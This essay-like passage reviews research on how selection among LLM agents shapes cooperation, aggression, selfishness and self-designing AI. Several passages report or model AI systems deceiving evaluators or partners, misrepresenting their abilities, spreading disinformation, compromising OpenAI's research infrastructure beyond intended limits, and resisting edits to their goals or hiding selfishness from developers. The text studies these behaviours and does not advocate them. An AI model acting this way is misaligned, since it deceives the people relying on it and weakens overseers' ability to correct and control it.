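Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. For each style of prompt, a model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, which ChatGPT-4o turned into computer programs. Each population had 12 players, each with one of these three attitudes. Every pair played 1,000 rounds, with each player drawing a strategy at random from those written for its attitude. The strategies could respond to past moves but could not see the opponent's attitude or code. After each tournament, a copy of one player replaced a player chosen at random, and higher earners were more likely to be copied. The process ended when all players had the same attitude.

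If attitudes made no difference, each would win a third of the runs that began with equal numbers. Aggression won only 4% to 19% of them, depending on the model and prompt. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) found a similar range, 2% to 27%, for four newer models. Aggression did worse than chance even when eight of the 12 players were aggressive at the start.

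The reason is the payoffs. These are the average payoffs per round for ChatGPT-4o's strategies under the plainest prompt, in a game where each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection.

| Payoff to this player | Against an aggressive player | Against a cooperative player |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.81 | 2.09 |
| Cooperative | 1.55 | 3.00 |

An aggressive player outscores its cooperative partner, 2.09 to 1.55, but cooperative players earn 3.00 from each other. Aggression, like extortion, therefore spreads poorly among cooperators. It is still the best reply to aggression here, so it can persist once it is common. With eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral players, all three types average 1.94 per round, so selection should favour none of them. Aggression won 66% of the runs that began with this mix, almost exactly its starting share of 67%.

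Mistakes help aggressors. Aggression won more often from an equal start when each move had a 10% chance of being reversed. This held in all 12 of Zúñiga Bolívar's combinations of model and prompt, with a range of 14% to 40%. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise hides aggression, because a deliberate defection looks the same as an accidental one.

The attitudes came from the prompts, and selection only chose among them. The neutral strategies are more informative about the models themselves. They cooperated with each other and with the cooperative strategies almost all the time, mostly by playing something like tit for tat. The models used ideas from game theory even when the game was disguised, for example as a trade negotiation. Their cooperation may therefore come as much from the game theory literature in their training data, or from training that rewards agreeable behaviour, as from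 any reasoning about payoffs.

Aggression may also lose because the models are bad at writing aggressive strategies. Zúñiga Bolívar had each model criticise and rewrite its own strategies, as Willis and colleagues had done. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this raised aggression's share of wins from 2% to 23% when each type of player started in equal numbers, and from 12% to 59% when aggressive players started as the majority. The change was much smaller for GPT-5.4 Mini. More refinement of strategies may thus reduce the advantage of cooperation. Most of these experiments use small or old models to save money.

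### When partners may never meet again

Repetition supports cooperation only if another round is likely enough. With the payoffs from the extortion example, threatening never to cooperate again after a defection can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least one-half.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports tournaments on both sides of this threshold. Most had 24 agents, with two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. The models knew the probability that a match would end after each round and could see the match's history. After each of five phases, types that scored above average gained copies and the rest lost them.

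When the game had a 75% chance of ending after each round, another round was too unlikely to support cooperation. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 2% of its moves and grew from two agents to 16, while GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96% and had died out by the third phase. When the chance of ending was 10%, Gemini cooperated 85% of the time and stayed at two agents, while GPT-4o mini grew to three. Both models had the same instructions, so the prompt can't explain the difference. Selection favoured the model that responded to the length of the relationship, as the theory predicts.

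However, Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and rounding erased small advantages. A type with two agents had to score about 12% above average to gain a third agent. This may be why the population of newer models did not change when matches had a 25% chance of ending.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared one-shot games with several arrangements that can make cooperation rational. Six agents, including ones based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4o, were told to maximise their own points and played four social dilemmas in every combination. The paper then calculated how the models' shares of the population would change over 1,000 steps if users kept moving to models that earned more points. The agents themselves did not inherit or rewrite anything.

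In one arrangement, agents played repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round. In another, agents could let a mediator act for them. Everyone knew the mediator's plan, such as cooperating only if all players had delegated to it. That plan resembles CliqueBot, which cooperates only with its own copies. Agents could also sign contracts that moved points between them depending on what each did, much like the deposits described earlier. The agents themselves proposed mediators and contracts and voted on them. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

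| Arrangement | Average payoff with equal shares | Average payoff after selection |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The direction of selection depends on the arrangement, as the theory predicts. In one-shot games, only GPT-4o cooperated often, and selection eliminated it. In the other three rows, cooperation became nearly total, which the theory does not guarantee because universal defection is still an equilibrium in all of them. Part of the increase in cooperation may be due to selection for competence, since GPT-4o and the small model Qwen3-30B handled the arrangements badly and cooperation rose as they disappeared. The remaining models mostly justified cooperating by pointing to their own payoffs.

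Seeing more of others' past behaviour didn't always help. When agents changed partners every round but could see a new partner's recent history, average payoffs reached 0.32. They fell to 0.23 when agents could also see the histories of the partner's earlier partners. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that their models handle long histories poorly. If so, the limit is the models' attention more than what they can observe. In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, by contrast, Claude agents cooperated less when the visible chain was cut from three rounds to one.

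### Large groups

An agent in a pair can punish a defector by defecting, but defecting in a large group hurts everyone and may go unnoticed. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied 512 simulated users with assistants based on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini. Each user also chose a selfish or collective attitude. The assistants used strategies that the models had written in advance for each attitude. They played 20 rounds in random groups of 4 or 64 and saw only how many players had cooperated in the previous round.

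Each user then looked at one other user's payoff and sometimes copied that user's model and attitude. The probability of copying was 50% if their payoffs were equal and rose to 73% at the largest possible gap. Each run lasted 2,000 generations, and rare random changes kept every type available. The table gives averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs, with welfare on a scale from the worst possible total payoff (0%) to the best (100%).

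| Game | Collective users in groups of 4 | Collective users in groups of 64 | Welfare in groups of 4 | Welfare in groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good: contributions double and everyone shares them | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk: enough players must pay to prevent a disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource: heavy use destroys it | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

The incentives in the public-goods game support the same conclusion. A player who contributes 1 unit gets back half of it (2/4) in a group of 4, but only about 3% (2/64) in a group of 64.

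Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to chance differences between groups. If half the users are collective, a collective user has a one-in-eight chance of meeting only other collective users in a group of 4, and almost no chance in a group of 64. But on average, random grouping gives collective users no more collective partners than selfish users get, so how the strategies respond to other agents probably matters too. An agent that stops contributing when others stop has a visible effect on three partners but hardly any on 63. The figures depend on how strongly payoffs guide imitation, but larger groups also carried more risk of a poor outcome at the other strengths Willis and colleagues tried.

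### Does the starting model matter more than selection?

In populations built on a single model, the choice of model often strongly affects the outcome. In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, success depended on the model. In Zúñiga Bolívar's, an initial majority of aggressive players won 12% of runs with one combination of model and prompt and 65% with another. Zúñiga Bolívar found that the company behind a model best predicted the outcome, but each company's model also coded its own strategies, so differences in programming skill may have contributed. The two Google models also differed sharply from each other.

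The model can also matter more than the instructions. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes simulated societies that share a resource and start out all altruistic, all selfish or evenly split. Survival differed significantly between models, but the initial share of altruists had no consistent effect across them. Some altruistic societies of smaller models harvested too little and starved.

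When models compete with each other, selection can overturn such differences. In the public-goods game with 512 users, Gemini's selfish strategies kept contributing until near the end, so even a group of only selfish Gemini assistants did well. But in the mixed population with groups of 64, selfish GPT-5.4 Mini assistants grew to 65% of users, selfish Gemini assistants fell to 16%, and welfare dropped to 4%. Testing Gemini only with copies of itself would have missed this, because the continued contributions that helped the all-Gemini group also made Gemini easy for other models to exploit.

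### Does visible code raise cooperation?

A language model can read its opponent's code and judge what it will do, rather than search for a proof as FairBot does. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* also takes this approach. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested these judgments by showing models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asking whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers scrambled all the names in the code. This level of accuracy would help cooperators spot defectors, but nobody had written these programs to mislead a reader.

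Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents write programs for each other to read. All the agents used Kimi K2 and had one of three instructions: maximise your payoff, maximise it without deceiving or exploiting others, or use deception where it helps. Each pair of agents played ten matches. Before each match, both agents could study the other's last program and write a new one, and the programs could read each other while they ran. The researchers used the average payoffs over ten such series to calculate how the shares of the three types of agent would change under selection.

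In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest cooperators and a population of deceivers could each resist the other types. In a game where players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's, plain payoff-maximisers took over from every starting mix. Visible code therefore did not guarantee that the cooperative type would win. This fits the theorems on program equilibrium, which allow both good and bad outcomes. The agents were labelled by their instructions rather than their behaviour, and those instructed to deceive seldom earned much more than their opponents.

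The agents made less use of visible code than the theory assumes. After the first match, their programs read the opponent's code much less and relied more on the opponent's past moves. In the prisoner's dilemma they settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which would also work if the code were hidden. Repeated play may therefore explain the cooperation that did occur. The main experiment had no version with hidden code, so we can't tell from it whether visible code raised cooperation. A better test would have the same agents play single-round games, some with visible code and some with hidden code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite an earlier study in which reinforcement learners that could see each other's policies did not converge on cooperation.

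### Agents that rewrite themselves to win

In most of these experiments, researchers copied or replaced agents, but agents that revise themselves can change faster. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on the results. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. This fits the prediction that deception benefits an agent when others can't verify what it is. The deception arose without selection between agents.

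Training can have a similar effect. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised language models to win over simulated audiences and measured what else changed:

- Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%.
- Vote share rose by 4.9% and disinformation in campaign messages by 22.3%.
- Engagement on social media rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%.

The misconduct increased even when the prompt told the models to stay truthful, so the pressure to win outweighed the instructions. As with the silent calculators, the trait that got worse was not part of the reward. But an audience that can't check claims rewards some deception, so these results alone don't show whether the misconduct came from that incentive or was a side effect of training.

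None of these agents chose its own learning algorithm. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents rewrote their programs and Ying and colleagues' agents rewrote their instructions, but the researchers decided how those revisions were made. The pricing experiments came closer, because the sellers' options, which researchers had selected, included different learning rules. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes designs, such as the Gödel Agent, that can also rewrite the part of themselves that produces the rewrites. Experiments with populations of such agents could test whether competition selects for ways of learning as well as ways of acting. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* proposes related simulations in which agents differ in how they form beliefs. One open question it lists is when selection would favour cautious agents over overconfident ones.

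## Would competition between real AI systems select in this way?

Most of the results so far describe a population in which successful types multiply and unsuccessful ones die out. Whether AI systems form such a population outside the laboratory is disputed.

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection acts on AI systems and will make them selfish. He started from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: individuals differ, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Natural selection occurs wherever all three hold, in software as well as in animals. AI systems seem to meet them, because companies build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever sells.

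Hendrycks used "selfishness" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent at the expense of others, whatever its motives. He expected companies and governments to adopt the most effective agents they could get, to beat their rivals. An agent with orders not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one with orders never to break it, so it will sometimes earn more. As agents took over more decisions, people would check them less and lose their influence over the next generation of agents.

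### Wild or domesticated?

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to predict selfishness, because dogs meet them too. Breeders have made many dog breeds meek and obedient, often by killing dogs that attacked people. Biologists usually call a species domesticated if humans control its reproduction. AI systems are domesticated by this standard, because companies decide which ones to develop, copy and release.

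Boudry and Friederich use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the textbook case, changes are small and undirected, and each individual inherits its traits from one or two parents. AI developers, by contrast, make large changes on purpose and borrow ideas from one another. Most importantly, they choose which systems to keep, with some understanding of what they want.

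One objection is that an AI system could work out what its developers are selecting for and hide its selfishness from them. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system would have to be selfish already, so the objection assumes what it sets out to prove. This is a good answer about where selfishness comes from, but a weaker one about whether it would spread. If training occasionally produced a selfish system for some other reason, hiding its selfishness would help it survive.

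Hendrycks's conclusion requires competition so strong that a developer who rejects a profitable but selfish agent loses out to one who accepts it. Boudry and Friederich's conclusion requires people to keep control of copying, want to remove selfish systems, and recognise them in time. They agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for money and computing time, as feral animals compete for food, selection could produce systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off.

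The faster selfish variants spread, the more of their copies owners have to find and delete to stop them. Suppose a selfish variant would spread 10% faster than a considerate one in each round of copying if nobody intervened. Owners can stop it by deleting 10% of its copies each round, because it then spreads slightly slower than the considerate one (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99). If it would spread twice as fast, they have to delete more than half. In both cases all owners have to take part, because the variant can otherwise take over among the systems of those who don't.

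Domestication also gives rivals and bystanders little protection, even though an owner's foresight makes agents less likely to turn against the owner. Boudry and Friederich point out that people have bred some dogs to fight, and that an army could fully control the reproduction of lethal AI systems. The firms that paid their managers partly for revenue also had foresight, and they used it to choose managers who would make their rivals back down. In the same way, an owner who wants an agent that bargains hard will select for one.

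### A model of AI that designs AI

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a case between natural selection and selective breeding. AI systems design their own successors, and humans decide how much computing power each system's successors get.

In biology, mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, so a population can return to where it started. Harris assumes instead that the possible programs form a tree. Each program has a certain probability of designing each of its possible successors, and no line ever returns to an earlier design. Humans have no control over these probabilities, but they set each program's fitness, f, which is the amount of computing power that its successors receive for every unit it uses itself. If the population contains y units of some program, and the program designs a particular successor with probability q,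 the next generation contains

q·f·y

units of that successor. A program's share of the population is its amount divided by the total.

A program's own fitness is a poor predictor of how its descendants will do. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but designs successors with a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 but designs successors with a fitness of 2, and all later generations keep the fitness of those successors. If each line starts with one unit, A's grows to 3 units in the first generation and stays there. B's has 1 unit in the first generation, 2 in the second and 4 in the third, when it overtakes A's. By the tenth generation, B's line has 512 units and makes up 99.4% of the combined total.

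Harris calls the long-run growth factor per generation the lineage exponent. If a program's line contains Z(t) units after t generations, its exponent is the value that

Z(t)^(1/t)

approaches as t grows. It is 1 for A and 2 for B. A line whose exponent is below that of the whole population shrinks to a negligible share, however well it starts. A brilliant negotiator that designs poor negotiators would therefore lose to a mediocre one that designs good ones.

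Selection does not necessarily raise fitness in this model. If every program designs a single successor slightly worse than itself, fitness falls in every generation because there are no alternatives for selection to favour. In biology, most mutations are harmful too, but offspring are mostly close copies of their parent, whereas a self-designing program might leave no copy of itself.

Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest value any line can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed probability of leaving a locked copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only copies of itself.

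For example, suppose a program with a fitness of 2 leaves a locked copy 10% of the time and otherwise designs programs with a fitness of 0.5, whose descendants do no better. One unit of the original produces 0.2 units of locked copies and 1.8 units of inferior programs. The locked copies double in each generation while the others halve. By the fourth generation there are 1.6 units of locked copies and 0.225 of the others, so the locked copies have grown from 10% of the population to 88%.

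A weaker safeguard doesn't achieve this. If each program has a 10% chance of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, but not a locked one, average fitness can rise and fall forever. Harris shows only that its long-run geometric mean will be at least 10% of the highest fitness within reach. Locked copies don't suffice either if fitness has no upper limit. A new program can be so successful that its successors outnumber all earlier locked copies, and most of those successors can be failures. If this keeps happening, useless programs can repeatedly make up most of the population even while average fitness grows without limit.

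### When fitness includes deception

Humans may want something other than what they reward. In one version of the model, a program's fitness is the sum of a reward for being useful and a reward for deceiving its evaluators. If programs can maximize both rewards at once, and the conditions for rising fitness hold, selection drives both to the maximum.

If deception gets in the way of usefulness, competition can select a less useful program. Suppose the best honest program scores 10 for usefulness, while a deceptive one scores 8 for usefulness and 3 for making itself look better than it is. The deceptive program wins with a fitness of 11. As with agents that deceive their partners, the outcome depends on whether deception adds more fitness than it takes away.

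High average fitness also doesn't guarantee safety. Under Harris's theorem, the share of programs with low fitness shrinks toward zero, but those programs may never disappear. Even a tiny share could be too much if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe.

The model gives each program a fixed fitness, whatever other programs are doing. In hawk-dove, fitness depends on the opponent, because a hawk earns 4 from a dove and −1 from another hawk. Harris leaves out communication, coalitions and strategic interaction between lines, and programs in the model can't adjust their designs to the rest of the population. The results therefore don't settle whether altruists, bullies or agents that cooperate only with their own kind would win.

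In a model that included interaction, a bully's early success would be a poor guide to its lineage exponent if it designed more bullies, because its descendants would increasingly meet each other.

### How much of AI do AI systems design?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) is the company's latest attempt to measure how much its own agents speed up its research. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the report estimates that in October, without human intervention, agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so better delegation may explain part of the increase.

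Agents are much better at some parts of the work than at others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed at 75% of complex tasks that involved writing code for inference, which means running a finished model. Researchers who spoke to OpenAI also criticised the agents' judgement. The researchers said that people had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

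Other measurements support this. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision. The research group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration.

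People still do most of the selecting. OpenAI's earlier report from September, *Research acceleration* (2026), states that people set the company's research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a very small part of what agents wrote. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

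In Harris's terms, AI systems now supply a growing part of the variation between generations, while humans still determine fitness. This is closer to domestication than to natural selection. But AI agents already do much of the monitoring of training runs, and humans have less control over selection when they rely on AI systems' reports than when they examine the systems themselves.

### Where the theory fits badly

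The stability condition assumes a very large population, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models. Among so few competitors, luck matters more, and spite can be an advantage even if nobody notices it. But there are far more agents than developers, and millions of users and firms choose between models, instructions and tools. Selection among these choices can work much as the theory describes. Developers also copy one another, so a disposition can spread even if the company that introduced it fails.

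Selection also takes time. If a variant spreads 10% faster than the rest each round, it needs about 48 rounds to grow from 1% of a population to half of it. If each round is a new version of a leading model and there are four a year, this takes 12 years. If each round is a week, after which users reconsider their choice of agent, it takes less than a year. Dispositions that users can change, such as how hard an agent bargains, should therefore respond to competition sooner than those that only a new model can change.

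The task may also change before selection is complete. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* makes this point about human institutions. When technology changes quickly, a practice that helps at one stage may not have time to spread before the next stage makes it useless. Assadi expects competitive pressure to matter more if technological change eventually slows.

Large jumps between versions also obscure selection on dispositions, because each jump changes many traits at once. In the effort game, a rare altruist had an advantage of only 0.4%. If a new model is 20% more productive than its rivals, it will spread whether it is altruistic, selfish or mildly spiteful. For now, the dispositions of the most widely used agents probably depend more on the habits of whichever developer has the best model than on any advantage those dispositions give. Selection on dispositions should become clearer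 when competing models are about equally capable, or when a disposition has a large effect on payoffs, as refusing to yield does in hawk-dove.

Large changes can also move a population to states that small steps can't reach. For example, a developer who updates every copy of a model at once could turn enough hare hunters into stag hunters for stag hunting to spread. The argument that selection can always improve on plain payoff-maximisers by adding a very weak disposition is less relevant when designers can compare very different systems.

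Owners can veto a system, and they have done so. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service that it used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The theory's payoff tables don't include an owner who can stop the game. But the agents had already acted outside the limits OpenAI intended before it stepped in.

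An agent might also resist selection by refusing edits to its goals. Assadi describes how an artificial general intelligence could keep its goals unchanged for a very long time. It wouldn't have to age or die, it could correct errors in its stored data, and someone could restore an earlier copy if its goals drifted.

Stable goals prevent change within a line, but they don't prevent other lines from growing faster. If the rivals of a goal-protecting line grow 10% faster per round, that line falls from half of the population to 1% in the same 48 rounds. It can avoid this decline only if it controls the resources that its rivals need. In Assadi's example, AI systems with fixed goals also make the important decisions and enforce the laws, so they can stop others from competing.

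### Changing what selection rewards

Several measures could change which procedures win, and each works on a different assumption of the theory.

Verification changes what agents can see of one another. It has strong mathematical support, including the proofs about FairBot and similar programs, but weaker experimental support. The contracts and mediators that led language models to cooperate bind actions without revealing how an agent decides, and the main experiment with visible code had no comparison with hidden code. Verification could also help bullies, which gain when other agents recognise them.

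Harris suggests giving computing power to programs according to their results on well-defined, objective tasks, rather than how useful they seem to people. This would remove the reward for deceiving human judges. The evidence for it is a theorem about a simplified model, and Harris accepts that programs could still exploit flaws in the tasks. In the simulated market that charged agents for every token, selection similarly favoured short answers over accurate ones, although no human judged them.

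Objective criteria also don't reduce conflict between agents. Profit is already an objective measure, and the 4 that a hawk takes from a dove is real profit. Someone would have to change the payoffs to change this result.

Liability for harm to third parties makes an agent's owner pay for losses that would otherwise fall on others. In the earlier pricing example, the two sellers gained 25 from colluding, and their buyers lost 87.5. If courts made the sellers compensate buyers in full whenever they detected collusion, colluding would stop being profitable once courts detected more than about 29% of cases (25/87.5 = 0.286). With higher damages, a lower detection rate would be enough to make collusion unprofitable.

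Boudry and Friederich take their evidence from other dangerous technologies. Competition between airlines didn't make flying more dangerous, because passengers wanted safety, regulators demanded it, and accidents were expensive. A bomb destroyed a Pan Am aircraft over Lockerbie in 1988, which revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, although critics had predicted that competition would erode safety standards.

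These examples don't isolate the effect of liability, because engineering knowledge and regulation improved at the same time. Airline passengers can also choose a different airline. The victims of a hard-bargaining or colluding AI agent are often not its customers, so its owner could lose nothing by harming them unless the law intervened. Liability for AI would therefore have to deter some of the harm that consumer choice helped deter in aviation.

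Boudry and Friederich name two further differences. Regulators of nuclear reactors can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as loss of coolant, whereas a general-purpose AI system can cause harm in many unrelated ways. Developers also have a poor understanding of how their models work internally. Boudry and Friederich don't think either difference would make selection blind, and note that farmers improved crops for millennia without knowing about genes. But both differences make it harder to establish liability, which requires showing which system caused a loss.

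Limits on self-modification change which variants can arise. They would also make verification more valuable, because a partner could rely on a proof about an agent for as long as the agent couldn't rewrite itself. Harris's theorem is a reason to keep some copies that can't change, since these preserve the fitness a line has already reached.

This helps only if fitness reflects what people want. If evaluators reward deception, locked copies preserve the best deceivers. A locked hawk's threats are also more credible than those of a hawk that could change its strategy. Limits on self-modification therefore seem safest when combined with rules about which versions an owner may lock.

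Coordination can weaken competition. Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The historical example is the spread of agriculture. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farming societies usually won when the two fought over territory. Thousands of years later, nearly everyone lived by farming, although nobody had chosen this for humanity.

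Assadi names three conditions that could prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that people don't want. States or other powerful groups could reach the same result by agreement. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each community could ignore what its rivals were doing.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these three conditions, its probability is at least the probability that all three are absent. Suppose someone gives a world government a 30% chance, strong coordination a 40% chance if there is no world government, and a strong defensive advantage a 30% chance if there is neither. The probability that none occurs is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 29%. Assadi wants to show how confident a person must be about at least one of the conditions to dismiss an evolutionary future, not to defend a particular estimate.

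History offers some evidence that societies can resist competitive pressure. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer and loosening the rules would probably make their economies more competitive. The small number of leading AI developers should make an agreement easier to reach and monitor, but it also gives each developer more reason to want its rivals to do badly.

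Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory. OpenAI argues that the law should require companies to publicly track how far their AI systems are improving themselves. These calls are weak evidence that an agreement to slow down would hold, because each company would still gain by continuing while the others slowed.

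An agreement would also have to cover the alternatives to whatever it restricted, because developers could otherwise move resources to them. In August 2026, OpenAI placed extra security restrictions on its Astra model because of what it might be able to do in cyberattacks. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but about 85% of the lost computing power went to other models.
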